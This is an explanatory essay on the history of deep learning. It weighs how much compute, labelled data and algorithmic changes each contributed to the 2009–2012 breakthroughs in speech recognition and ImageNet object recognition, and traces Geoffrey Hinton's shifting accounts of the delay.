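# Compute, Data and Algorithms in the Deep Learning Breakthroughs in Speech and Object Recognition

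## The two breakthroughs and what it means to ask for their cause

Between 2009 and 2012, deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with several layers, overtook the established methods in speech recognition and object recognition. A typical speech recogniser of the time combined two statistical models. One modelled the order and timing of sounds, and the other scored how well each short slice of a recording matched each sound. In 2009 two graduate students replaced the scoring model with a deep network and slightly beat the best results on TIMIT, a small benchmark of recorded sentences. Essentially the same network beat the best large-vocabulary systems in 2010, according to Bengio, LeCun and Hinton's *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), and by 2012 Google was using a version of it for voice search on Android phones.

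Object recognition changed more abruptly. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, with a network later called AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. Most computer vision researchers soon dropped their hand-designed methods. The breakthroughs in speech and object recognition both used backpropagation, a learning algorithm from the 1980s, and Hinton attributes the long delay mainly to slow computers and small datasets.

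### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function to get its output. For an image, the bottom layer receives the brightness of every pixel, and the top layer produces one score for each possible answer, which means ten scores for reading a digit and a thousand in the ImageNet contest. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a network with more than one of them is called deep. The graph of the fixed function can't be a straight line, because several layers that only multiplied and added would be equivalent to a single layer. Older networks mostly used smooth S-shaped functions. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

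Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare to knobs. The knobs start at random settings. The training program feeds in a few examples and measures how far the scores are from the right answers. It then works out whether turning each knob up a little would raise or lower the error, and turns each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this with one small batch of examples after another until the error stops falling.

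The difficult step is working out how each weight affects the error. A weight in the top layer affects it directly, but a weight near the input affects it only through the layers above. Backpropagation works down from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule from calculus. Suppose a toy network has one hidden unit and one output unit, both of which pass positive totals through unchanged. The input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit puts out 1. The second weight is 3, so the output is 3. The correct answer is 2. If the error is half the squared difference, it is 0.5, and it rises at a rate of 3 − 2 = 1 as the output rises. The second weight multiplies a hidden output of 1, so the error's rate for that weight is 1 × 1 = 1. The hidden unit affects the output through a weight of 3, so the rate for the hidden unit is 3 × 1 = 3. The first weight multiplies an input of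 2, so its rate is 2 × 3 = 6. Lowering each weight by a hundredth of its rate gives weights of 0.44 and 2.99, which reduces the output to about 2.63 and the error to about 0.2. A real network does the same with millions of weights, and one pass down the layers gives all the rates.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation famous in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986), but they had reinvented it. The Nobel Committee for Physics notes in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) that others had already applied the method to related problems. The committee gives the three more credit for showing that a network with a hidden layer could use it to learn tasks that are impossible without such a layer.

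Image networks are usually also convolutional, which means they apply the same small feature detectors at every position. A detector for a slanted edge then works in the top left corner as well as in the middle, and the network needs far fewer separate weights. Yann LeCun and his colleagues developed such networks to read handwritten digits, and from the mid-1990s several American banks used them to read cheques. AlexNet was a convolutional network with a few new elements.

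### Labels, overfitting and graphics chips

The toy calculation needed the correct answer, 2, because without it there is no error to pass back. This kind of training therefore needs labelled data, which are examples paired with the right answer, such as a photograph and the name of the object it shows. People have to supply the labels. For ImageNet, the dataset behind the contest, three paid workers looked at each of 14 million images, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. From 2006, researchers could partly get around the need for labels with unsupervised pre-training. Each layer first learns, without labels, to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, and backpropagation with labels then adjusts the result.

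A network with many weights can also learn the wrong thing. If every canoe in the training photographs appears with a red jacket, the network may learn to rely on the jacket. It will then do well on the photographs it has seen and badly on new ones. This is called overfitting, and researchers detect it by testing on examples not used in training. AlexNet was very prone to it, and in the slides for their contest entry, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) wrote that the network "overfits a lot". A label that picks one class out of a thousand carries about ten bits of information, so 1.2 million labelled images supplied some 12 million bits to set 60 million weights.

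Penalising large weights and stopping training early both reduce overfitting, but Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, objected that both methods do so by removing much of the network's modelling power. A very large training set preserves that power but requires a great deal of computation. More data is therefore of limited use to a laboratory without the computing power to process it, and the possible causes of the breakthroughs are already hard to separate.

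Graphics processing units, or GPUs, cut the time needed to train neural networks. A computer's central processor does calculations more or less one at a time. A GPU, a chip for video games, has hundreds of small execution units that draw different parts of the screen simultaneously. This design suits neural networks because the units within a layer do not depend on one another, so a GPU can compute thousands of weighted sums in parallel. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. The size of the speedup is less certain. LeCun and colleagues write that GPUs let researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster at the time of the 2009 speech work, while Understanding AI puts the advantage for AlexNet at hundreds of times. The figures do not strictly conflict, since the chips and networks differed, but the larger one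 seems to be based on the count of 512 execution units per chip, and the smaller is probably more reliable.

### Where compute ends and algorithms begin

Explanations of the breakthroughs usually cite compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network, which depends on the speed of the hardware, the number of chips and the training time. Data here means labelled data. An algorithmic change is any change in a network's design or training method, such as a new non-linear function, a new way of setting the initial weights or a way to reduce overfitting. The ingredients of AlexNet are hard to sort into these three categories.

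Data augmentation, for instance, makes extra training examples out of existing ones. AlexNet trained on patches of 224 by 224 pixels, cut at random from 256 by 256 images and sometimes mirrored. This multiplies the training set by 2,048 (32 positions across, 32 down, two orientations), though the resulting examples are nearly copies of each other. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the network overfitted substantially without the patches, which would have forced the team to use much smaller networks.

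Nobody took another photograph for this or wrote another label. What entered the system was a programmer's knowledge that a dog is still a dog three pixels further to the left, and a researcher in 1990 could have applied the same knowledge to whatever images were at hand. So augmentation counts as an algorithmic change, even if its benefit is measurable in data. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) does exactly that. It fits a curve of the form f(x) = ax^(−c) + b to the performance of models with x real training samples, once with augmentation and once without, and then reads off how many more real samples the plain model would need to draw level:

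extra samples = f_plain⁻¹(f_augmented(x)) − x

If training on 10,000 images with augmentation works as well as training on 25,000 without it, the augmentation is worth 15,000 images. But the value of this algorithmic change depends on how much data there already is. Some kinds of augmentation become less useful as real images are added, because the altered images do not quite match real ones, while mirroring helps even with large datasets.

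Fast GPU code is hard to classify for a different reason. *Deep Learning for AI* names Krizhevsky's very efficient use of GPUs as one of two keys to the ImageNet victory, along with the labelled images, and writing such code takes great ingenuity. But slower code would have produced the same network given enough weeks. The fast code increased the number of operations a chip performed in a day, so it belongs with compute. A ReLU also saves time, but it does so by changing the network itself, which then reaches a given error in fewer steps, so it counts as an algorithmic change. If the main question is whether human ideas or cheaper chips drove progress, the code fits better with the ideas.

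Network size is the hardest factor to classify as compute or algorithms. A document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Although a thousandfold enlargement is literally a change of design, nobody had to discover that networks can be bigger. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the main limits on size as GPU memory and the training time the team would tolerate, which was five or six days on two GPUs. The credit therefore goes to compute when a faster chip makes a larger version of the same design practical.

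This rule does not settle every case. Memory is not measured in operations, and AlexNet was too big for the three gigabytes on one GPU. Splitting it across two GPUs changed its design, because the halves exchanged signals only at certain layers. A larger network also overfits more on the same images, so part of the benefit of extra compute depended on having enough labelled data and on methods such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

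### Four questions inside "which mattered most?"

Even with the factors defined, "which mattered most?" can mean several things. One meaning is which factor the breakthrough could not have happened without. Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s because chips were too slow, and that even with a supercomputer he would have lacked the images to train it. That seems right, and it makes compute and data both necessary, but this test cannot rank them because both meet it equally.

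Whether a factor was sufficient, given everything else already in place, is a separate question. Every entrant in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests had the dataset, but older methods won both times with modest gains, so the dataset was not enough to produce a breakthrough with those methods. The contests don't show how a deep network would have performed with it in 2010, because nobody entered one until 2012.

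Others are asking why a breakthrough happened when it did. Backpropagation was well known after 1986, CUDA dates from 2006, ImageNet from 2009 and AlexNet from 2012. The last ingredient to arrive determines the date of a breakthrough, but that is a weak reason to give it the credit, because the order of arrival is partly an accident. If someone had assembled ImageNet in 1995, the same reasoning would have led people to credit the chips.

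Finally, one can ask how much each factor adds while the others stay fixed. This is the version that experiments can answer, usually through an ablation, which removes or changes one component and measures how much performance drops. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) acknowledge in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that training was so slow, even on GPUs, that nobody could run the experiments needed to establish which parts of the recipe made it work. Pre-training triggered the breakthrough but later proved unnecessary where labelled data was very plentiful, so a result about pre-training from a small dataset would not have carried over to a large one.

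An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A recogniser makes 20 errors on a test, and two improvements, A and B, are available.

| System | Errors | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 0 |
| A alone | 18 | 2 |
| B alone | 18 | 2 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |

Whichever of A and B is introduced first removes 2 errors, and the other then removes 8. The second therefore seems to contribute more, although A and B are interchangeable in the table. Both are necessary for the full gain of 10, and neither is sufficient. In an ablation, removing either factor from the finished system adds 8 errors, so the two contributions sum to 16 for an improvement of 10. Adding each separately to the old system removes 2 errors, for a total of only 4. Both sums are correct, but they differ from 10 because six of the errors disappear only when A and B are both present. No measurement can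 assign those six to one factor, but they can be divided by a convention such as the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been introduced. It gives A and B 5 each.

Factors may also overlap. If A and B had each removed 8 errors alone but still only 10 together, ablating either one would have added back just 2 errors, which could make both look unimportant. Dropout and a larger dataset might well overlap in this way, since both reduce overfitting. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports evidence of such overlap in later language models, from ablations in which combined improvements yielded less than the product of their separate effects. It also finds that the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm is used as the reference.

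## Hinton's explanation and how it changed

Hinton has explained many times since 2006 why backpropagation took so long to succeed. He always cites slow computers and small datasets, but his accounts differ in how far short he says they fell and in how much he blames the design of the networks.

### What Hinton believed before

After the 1986 paper, Hinton and his colleagues thought backpropagation would solve almost everything. In Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, Hinton recalled the example that persuaded the editors of *Nature* to publish. A small network received two parts of a statement about a family, such as a person and a relationship, and learned to predict the third. Hinton trained the network on 104 of the 112 statements.

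Hinton's January 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, give two reasons why machine learning researchers had largely given up on backpropagation by the 1990s. Backpropagation did not seem to make good use of several hidden layers, except in convolutional networks and a similar design for sequences. It also worked poorly in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as they read a sequence.

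Hinton told Mitchell that in the mid-1980s he himself considered backpropagation a silly idea compared with the Boltzmann machine, a kind of network that can learn the structure of its data without labels. He withdrew as an author of a book because backpropagation was its main subject, a decision he now calls a mistake.

For a long time afterwards, Hinton thought the mistake was learning from labels. Almost all data is unlabelled, and an image contains far more information than the name of the object in it. He thought a network should first learn what images look like, and use the few labels only at the end to draw the boundaries between categories. The slides describe this as learning p(image), the probability of an image, rather than p(label | image), the probability of a label given the image. This reasoning led to unsupervised pre-training.

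The slides also list local optima among the faults of backpropagation. A local optimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve, although a better setting exists elsewhere. In an interview for a history of AI at the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton called the fear of local optima a myth. He said people found it so plausible that they never checked whether a trained network was really stuck in one. He blamed the myth on symbolic AI, the rival school that programmed computers with explicit rules. But his own slides contain a mild form of it, describing the local optima of deep networks as "far from optimal".

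### From thousands of times too slow to millions

In 2006, Hinton wrote that one type of deep network had been held back since the 1980s by slow computers, small datasets and poor initial weights. He made this a general explanation in 2012, in a lecture on the ups and downs of backpropagation for *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, an online course by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues. He said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. He added that researchers had typically made the initial weights too small, so the error signal died away as it passed down through the layers.

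Hinton ended the lecture with a written bet from 1995. Larry Jackel, who led a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Vapnik was the leading proponent of support vector machines, the method that had displaced them. Hinton thought both men were wrong, because the obstacle was practical and neither the computers nor the datasets were big enough.

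Hinton gives much larger figures in the slides from January 2015. He lists four things that were wrong with backpropagation in 1986: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, "we initialized the weights in a stupid way", and the networks used the wrong type of non-linearity. The first concerns data, the second concerns compute, and the last two together make up one algorithmic cause.

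Computers did not become a thousand times faster between 2012 and 2015, so the estimate of how slow they had been must have changed for another reason. The different starting dates probably explain part of the change. The lecture explains why researchers abandoned backpropagation in the 1990s, whereas the question in the slides is about 1986. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, they become about a hundred times faster in ten years. That leaves a factor of about ten, which does not need explaining when the figures are this round.

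The 2015 slides also include a qualification about data that Hinton's shorter statements leave out. He writes that pre-training helps a lot when a network has few labels compared with its number of weights, and that anyone with enough computing power should always be training networks that large. His example is the brain, which has 10^14 connections and lives for about 10^9 seconds, or 100,000 connections for every second of life. Whether a dataset is too small therefore depends on the size of the network that someone can train on it, and a dataset that was once adequate can become too small when faster computers allow larger networks.

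By 2017 the short version of the explanation no longer included the algorithmic cause. That year Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton republished the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, with a new prologue and epilogue. In the prologue they attribute the disappointment of the 1980s to a lack of labelled data and computation. They mention initial weights only to say that many researchers had wrongly thought it too difficult to train a deep network from random ones. This is compatible with the 2015 slides, because some random weights are much better than others, but the emphasis is different. In the epilogue they give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks and call the labelled dataset of Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues "the essential missing ingredient".

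This is Hinton's strongest statement in favour of data, but it concerns only object recognition, at a time when researchers could already buy GPUs. It may therefore reflect little more than the order in which compute and data became available.

Hinton returned to the subject on stage at Google's developer conference in 2019, as VentureBeat reported in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses how AI might inform our understanding of the brain*. He said that he and his colleagues had blamed their algorithms and their choice of what the network should minimise, when the main problem was scale. But he kept part of his earlier view, and still expected unsupervised learning to win for a dataset of any given size once computers were fast enough.

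*Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing lecture that Hinton wrote with Bengio and LeCun two years later, gives algorithms a larger role. The three call GPUs and large datasets "key enablers", but they also credit the revival of the early 2000s to "a few elements which made it easy to train deeper networks". They describe the success of ReLUs, which let researchers train deep networks without pre-training each layer, as a pleasant surprise. They write that AlexNet, apart from a few novelties such as ReLUs and dropout, was basically the kind of network that LeCun and his collaborators had been developing for years.

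In his interview with Mitchell, released after his 2024 Nobel Prize, Hinton again treated the algorithmic faults as minor. He said that backpropagation was already the solution in the 1980s and that "we needed more data and more compute". He called the need for better units and better guards against overfitting "little problems". In his view, the breakthrough came in speech before vision because speech researchers already had millions of examples, thanks to a US defence research programme, and because speech is the easier task.

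Hinton suggested in the Edinburgh interview why so few people at the time suspected that slow computers were the problem. While discussing the disputes over symbolic AI in the 1970s, he said that both sides had assumed, reasonably enough, that computers would never become a million times faster. An increase of a hundred or even a thousand times would have seemed plausible.

### How the error signal dies away

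The initial weights and the non-linearity caused trouble in the same way: they weakened the signal that tells the lower layers how to change. The older networks often used logistic units, which turn a total input z into the output

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The output rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the slope at any point is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)). At z = 0 the output is 0.5, so the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is its maximum. At z = 4 the output is 0.98 and the slope is 0.018.

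Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of every unit it crosses and by the weight of every connection. In a chain of eight logistic units in which every weight is 1, each unit passes on at most a quarter of the signal, so at most 0.25^8, or about 0.000015, is left after all eight. The weights at the bottom then change at least 65,000 times more slowly than the weights at the top. Larger steps do not help, because a step large enough for the bottom weights would make the top ones overshoot by far. The weights in the lower layers therefore stay close to their random starting values, and the upper layers have to learn from the output of nearly random detectors.

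Small initial weights make this much worse. If each weight is 0.1, every layer passes on at most 0.025 of the signal, and eight layers leave at most about 1.5 × 10^(−13). A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25, but the slope is that steep only near z = 0, and large weights can push z far from zero. An input of 1 through a weight of 8 gives z = 8, where the slope is about 0.0003, so a single layer passes on less than 0.3% of the signal.

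In a real network, each unit receives error signals from many units above it, and signals with random signs partly cancel. With n units above and random weights of typical size s, the combined signal is about s√n times as large as a single one. For 400 units, weights of about 0.05 give a factor of 1, which would keep the signal steady if the slopes did not reduce it. Weights of about 0.01 give a factor of 0.2. The right size for the initial weights therefore depends on the width of the layer.

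The ReLU, whose output is max(0, z), has a slope of 1 for every positive z, however large, and 0 for every negative z, so the slopes of active units don't weaken the signal. A signal that crosses eight active ReLUs through weights of 1 arrives at full strength. An inactive ReLU blocks the signal, but different examples activate different units, so most weights still receive a strong signal from some examples. A unit that no example activates cannot learn. The AlexNet team guarded against this by adding a constant of 1 to each unit's total input in several layers, which made the inputs positive early in training.

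ReLUs do not stop small weights from shrinking the signal, however. Eight weights of 0.1 still reduce it to 10^(−8), even if every unit is active. Yet the AlexNet team chose initial weights in a fairly simple way, drawing them from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer, whatever its width. For a unit with 4,096 units above it, the formula gives 0.01 × 64 = 0.64, so the signal lost about a third of its strength even before inactive units blocked some of it. The network still learned, so it is hard to believe that a better choice of initial weights was decisive in 2012.

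The older non-linearity also didn't always prevent training. The hyperbolic tangent, the other common S-shaped function, has a slope of 1 at its centre and flattens only towards the ends. Backpropagation could train convolutional networks with several hidden layers, though it couldn't train other networks that deep. The vanishing signal therefore explains the failure of other deep networks better than it explains the delay in object recognition, where a convolutional network eventually won.

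### Hinton's ratios and two real networks

In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Comparing this network with AlexNet gives a rough check on Hinton's figures.

The layer sizes of AlexNet determine how many multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) it needs for an image. Its first layer has 290,400 units, and each one weights a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 numbers. That makes 105 million multiply-adds. The same calculation for the other seven layers brings the total to 0.72 billion. Training on an image costs about three times as much, because the pass down the layers takes roughly twice as many operations as the pass up. The team went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, which gives

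0.72 billion × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 2.3 × 10^17

| | 1989 digit network | AlexNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | 165 |
| Weights | 9,760 | 60 million | 6,000 |
| Multiply-adds per image, upward pass | 65,000 | 720 million | 11,000 |
| Passes through the training set | 23 | 90 | 4 |
| Multiply-adds in training | 3 × 10^10 | 2.3 × 10^17 | 7 million |

Hinton's 2012 figure of "hundreds" matches the growth in data, but his "thousands" for compute is far too low. His 2015 figure of "millions" matches the growth in compute, but his "thousands" for data is much too high.

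The figure of "thousands" for data is defensible, but only with a generous choice of what to compare. A digit label carries 3.3 bits and an ImageNet contest label carries ten, so the total information in the labels grew about 500 times. The full ImageNet collection had more than 15 million images, over 2,000 times as many as the digit set, and two of the seven networks in the winning contest entry trained on all of it first. Even the contest set is more than 11,000 times larger than the set of 104 family statements from 1986.

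The figure for compute is more reliable. Hinton spoke of the speed of computers, but the table counts total operations, so the ratio has to be adjusted for training time. The 1989 network trained for three days on a workstation and AlexNet for five or six days on two GPUs, which reduces the ratio to about 4 million. Chips that double in speed every eighteen months become about 40,000 times faster in 23 years. Hinton told Mitchell that GPUs made programs about thirty times faster, and AlexNet used two of them, which brings the expected gain to about 2.5 million. These rough numbers agree well enough. They also suggest that GPUs closed only a small part of the gap and that the ordinary progress of chips closed most of it. A workstation was not the fastest computer of 1989, so the gap would have been smaller for a laboratory with a supercomputer.

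The table also shows that compute and data are linked, since some of the extra compute was needed to process the extra data. The seven-million-fold growth in compute is the product of 165 times more images, four times more passes and 11,000 times more work per image. With the same number of passes through 7,291 images, AlexNet would have needed a 165th of its compute.

The ratios don't show how much growth was necessary. AlexNet used 1.2 million images, but it might have beaten its rivals with half as many. Whether data were "too small" or computers "too slow" also depends on the task. Reading ten digits is much easier than sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and the data and computers of the 1990s were sufficient for it, since banks were already using neural networks to read cheques.

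### How far to trust the account

Hinton took part in the events he explains, and he is not neutral about them. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he compares the rejection of neural networks to that of continental drift, a correct theory that nearly all geologists dismissed for decades. This comparison fits very well with an explanation in which the algorithm was already right in 1986 and only the machines and the data were lacking.

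Hinton's explanation also goes against his interest in one respect, because the algorithmic changes he now plays down are largely his own. He promoted pre-training, and he told Mitchell that his contributions to AlexNet were suggesting ReLUs, large image patches, and dropout, which he said had helped by about one percent. If he wanted to enlarge his part in the breakthrough, he would be unlikely to call better units and guards against overfitting little problems, so his judgement on algorithms is more credible than his role alone would suggest.

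Hinton's judgement has changed over time, though. He named one algorithmic fault in 2012 and two in 2015. The 2017 prologue mentions none, and in later interviews he treats them as minor, although they get more weight in his lecture with Bengio and LeCun. Overall, he has come to emphasise scale more. The occasion may explain some of this shift, since interview answers have to be short, but later experience probably explains more. By 2019 he had seen much larger networks keep improving as they grew, which is good evidence for the value of scale but only indirect evidence about what held back the networks of 1986.

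In the 2012 AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton ranked the ReLU as the most important of the network's unusual design features and wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the type of unit mattered little. Here a change in the algorithm substituted for faster chips. Hinton could be right that enough compute would have made up for poor units, but the compute available in 2012 might not have been enough.

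The division into three causes has become standard. The 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering went to seven people for modern machine learning. The prize's statement, QEPrize (2025), credits Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and John Hopfield with the conceptual foundations, Jensen Huang and Bill Dally of Nvidia with the hardware, and Fei-Fei Li with the datasets. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Modern machine learning innovators win 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* (2025) calls algorithms, hardware and datasets the "three core pillars" of the field.

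The prize statement credits the combination without ranking its parts. It also uses "algorithms" more broadly than Hinton's list of faults does. In the statement, the algorithmic contribution is the neural network itself, including ideas from the 1980s, without which modern machine learning could not exist. Hinton's list covers only what was still wrong with those networks after 1986. The prize committee can therefore be right that algorithms were indispensable, and Hinton can also be right that later changes to them did little to bring about the breakthroughs.

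## Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012, and the data it was trained on

Results from speech recognition test Hinton's explanation more directly than ratios between old and new networks do. Between 2009 and 2012, several laboratories trained deep networks and the older kind of recogniser on the same recordings, so the data stayed fixed while the method changed. Microsoft also had a recogniser of the older kind trained on more than six times as much speech, which gives a rough idea of how much more data the older method would need to match the new one.

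### What the deep network replaced

The older recogniser cut a recording into slices 25 milliseconds long, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. It reduced each slice to about 39 numbers describing the mix of frequencies and how that mix was changing.

A hidden Markov model represented each word as a chain of speech sounds, called phones, and each phone as a chain of three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. From one slice of audio to the next, the model either stayed in the same state or moved on, with probabilities estimated from the training recordings. The states were "hidden" because the recogniser received only the sound and had to infer them. To transcribe a sentence, the recogniser searched for the words whose chain of states best accounted for all the slices, while a language model favoured words that often follow one another.

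The search needs a score for every pairing of a slice x with a state s, namely the probability p(x | s) that the state would produce such a slice. A Gaussian mixture model supplied this score by adding up bell curves:

p(x | s) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

Each curve N has its centre μ at one typical version of the sound and a width σ for each of the 39 numbers. The weights w add up to 1. A vowel sounds different after "b" than after "s", so recognisers had separate states for each combination of a phone and its two neighbours, and pooled states that sounded alike. Microsoft's system for telephone speech had 9,304 of these context-dependent states, with 40 curves each. Each curve has 39 centre coordinates, 39 widths and one weight, so training had to set 9,304 × 40 × 79 ≈ 29.4 million numbers.

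The deep network replaced the Gaussian mixtures and left the rest of the recogniser in place. It took in several neighbouring slices, usually 11, and gave a probability for every state. This was p(s | x), whereas the mixtures had given p(x | s), so the recogniser divided it by p(s), the share of training slices that belong to the state. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.30 and the start of "sh" 0.06, and that silence makes up 30% of the training slices and the start of "sh" 1%. The scores are then 1 and 6, so the slice is better evidence for "sh", even though the network gave silence the higher probability.

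Hinton and colleagues give two reasons why a network should learn more from the same recordings. First, each bell curve in a Gaussian mixture is fitted to only the few slices near its centre, whereas a large share of the slices helps to set each weight in a network. Second, Gaussian mixtures in their usual form need input numbers that are roughly independent, so they benefit little from neighbouring slices, which closely resemble each other. Hinton and colleagues conclude that deep networks need less data than Gaussian mixtures to perform as well, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the networks had done better by using more data.

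The laboratories still needed the older Gaussian-mixture recogniser to label the network's training data. People had transcribed the words in each recording, but nobody had marked which state each hundredth of a second belonged to. The laboratories used the recogniser to fit the known words to the sound, a step called forced alignment, and trained the network on the resulting state for each slice. This turns an hour of transcribed speech into 360,000 labelled examples, although neighbouring examples are nearly identical.

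### The networks of the 1990s

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan developed this combination of a neural network and a hidden Markov model around 1990, and Tony Robinson pioneered the use of recurrent networks in it. They needed unusual hardware. According to *Deep Learning for AI*, Robinson used transputers, processors designed to work together in large numbers, and Morgan's group used digital signal processors, chips made for tasks such as filtering sound. These processors provided enough computing power to make neural networks competitive with the best scoring models of the time.

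Fifteen years later, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton still listed Robinson's recurrent network in the results table of *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*. Its phone error rate on TIMIT was 26.1%, compared with 27.3% for a hidden Markov model with context-dependent states. The phone error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra phones divided by the number of phones spoken. The word error rate is calculated the same way, using words.

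Yet the networks did not displace Gaussian mixtures. They had only one or two hidden layers, and their outputs represented phones regardless of context. Researchers long assumed that a network could not tell thousands of context-dependent states apart, as Yu, Seide and Li (2012) recall in a short version of Microsoft's *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. Gaussian mixtures were also easier to train across many computers. Around 1999 the field largely turned to using neural networks to supply extra input for Gaussian mixtures, according to *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012).

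### New results on old recordings

The 2009 experiment used TIMIT, a collection of sentences read aloud by Americans, which the Linguistic Data Consortium has distributed since 1993. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton trained on 462 speakers. They left out the sentences that every speaker reads, because these could have biased the results. The remaining speech, about three hours, gave about 1.1 million labelled slices, close to the number of images AlexNet trained on.

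Their best network had four hidden layers of 2,048 units, followed by a layer of 128 units and 183 outputs, three for each of 61 phones. Its phone error rate was 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result. According to Hinton's slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, the earlier result came from averaging several models.

A rough calculation suggests why nobody had done this in 1993. The network has about 14 million weights, and one pass of backpropagation through the training set takes

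14 million × 3 × 1.1 million ≈ 4.6 × 10^13 multiply-adds

That is about 1,500 times the arithmetic in the entire three-day training of the 1989 digit network. Even on a workstation with chips four years newer, a single pass would have taken about two years, or perhaps some months with better-optimised code. On a GPU in 2009, a pass took about 13 minutes.

The TIMIT result alone did not clearly favor deep networks. Hinton and colleagues report that another group made a similar improvement at about the same time by applying the best Gaussian-mixture techniques to TIMIT. That group's system reached an error rate of 21.7%, while a later deep network reached 22.4% with the usual 39 numbers per slice of audio. The deep network did better, at 20.7%, only when it received less processed frequency measurements.

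The large-vocabulary results were much more convincing. Dahl and colleagues trained a network on 24 hours of spoken queries to Bing's mobile search, recorded in real use in 2008, with noise and mumbling. The network transcribed 69.6% of test queries without a mistake, compared with 63.8% for the best Gaussian-mixture system.

Seide, Li and Yu then used Switchboard, about 300 hours of telephone conversations from the early 1990s, in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), and cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. In 2012, Navdeep Jaitly and colleagues at Google described a network trained on about 5,870 hours of voice input. Hinton and colleagues put these results in one table with two others. The figures are word error rates, except for Bing, where they are the share of queries with any mistake.

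| Task | Hours of training speech | Deep network | Older method, same data | Older method, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | |
| Switchboard, first test | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, second test | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3% | | 16.0% (far more hours) |

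The deep networks' advantage over the older system did not grow with the hours of training speech. The networks removed 16% of the older system's errors with 24 hours, 7% with 50, a third with 309, 9% with 1,400 and 23% with 5,870. How much the older system already adjusted for each speaker seems to explain more of the variation. The networks gained least on broadcast news and YouTube, the only two of the five tasks where both systems received sound adjusted to the speaker's voice. Deep networks seem to cancel out differences between speakers in their lower layers, so they add less when the sound has already been adjusted.

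By 2013 the reduction in errors on Switchboard had passed 40%. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, called this arguably the largest gain from any single technology in speech recognition. He was describing his own group's invention, but even a one-third reduction in errors on a public benchmark is very large for the field.

The Linguistic Data Consortium's current edition of Switchboard dates from 1997, fourteen years before Seide and colleagues' result, and the broadcast news recordings are from 1996 and 1997. So new data can't explain why deep networks began to win on these tasks when they did.

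### How much data the new method was worth

On the first Switchboard test, the deep network trained on 309 hours of speech did about as well as Microsoft's older system trained on 2,000 hours. Taken at face value, this means the older system needed about 6.5 times as much speech to get similar results.

The older system had several advantages besides data. It adapted to each speaker, went over each recording several times and combined competing transcripts, while the deep network did none of this. The older system's training recordings also came from Fisher, a later collection of telephone calls, as did the calls in the first test. The 2,000 hours alone would probably not have brought its error rate down to 18.6%.

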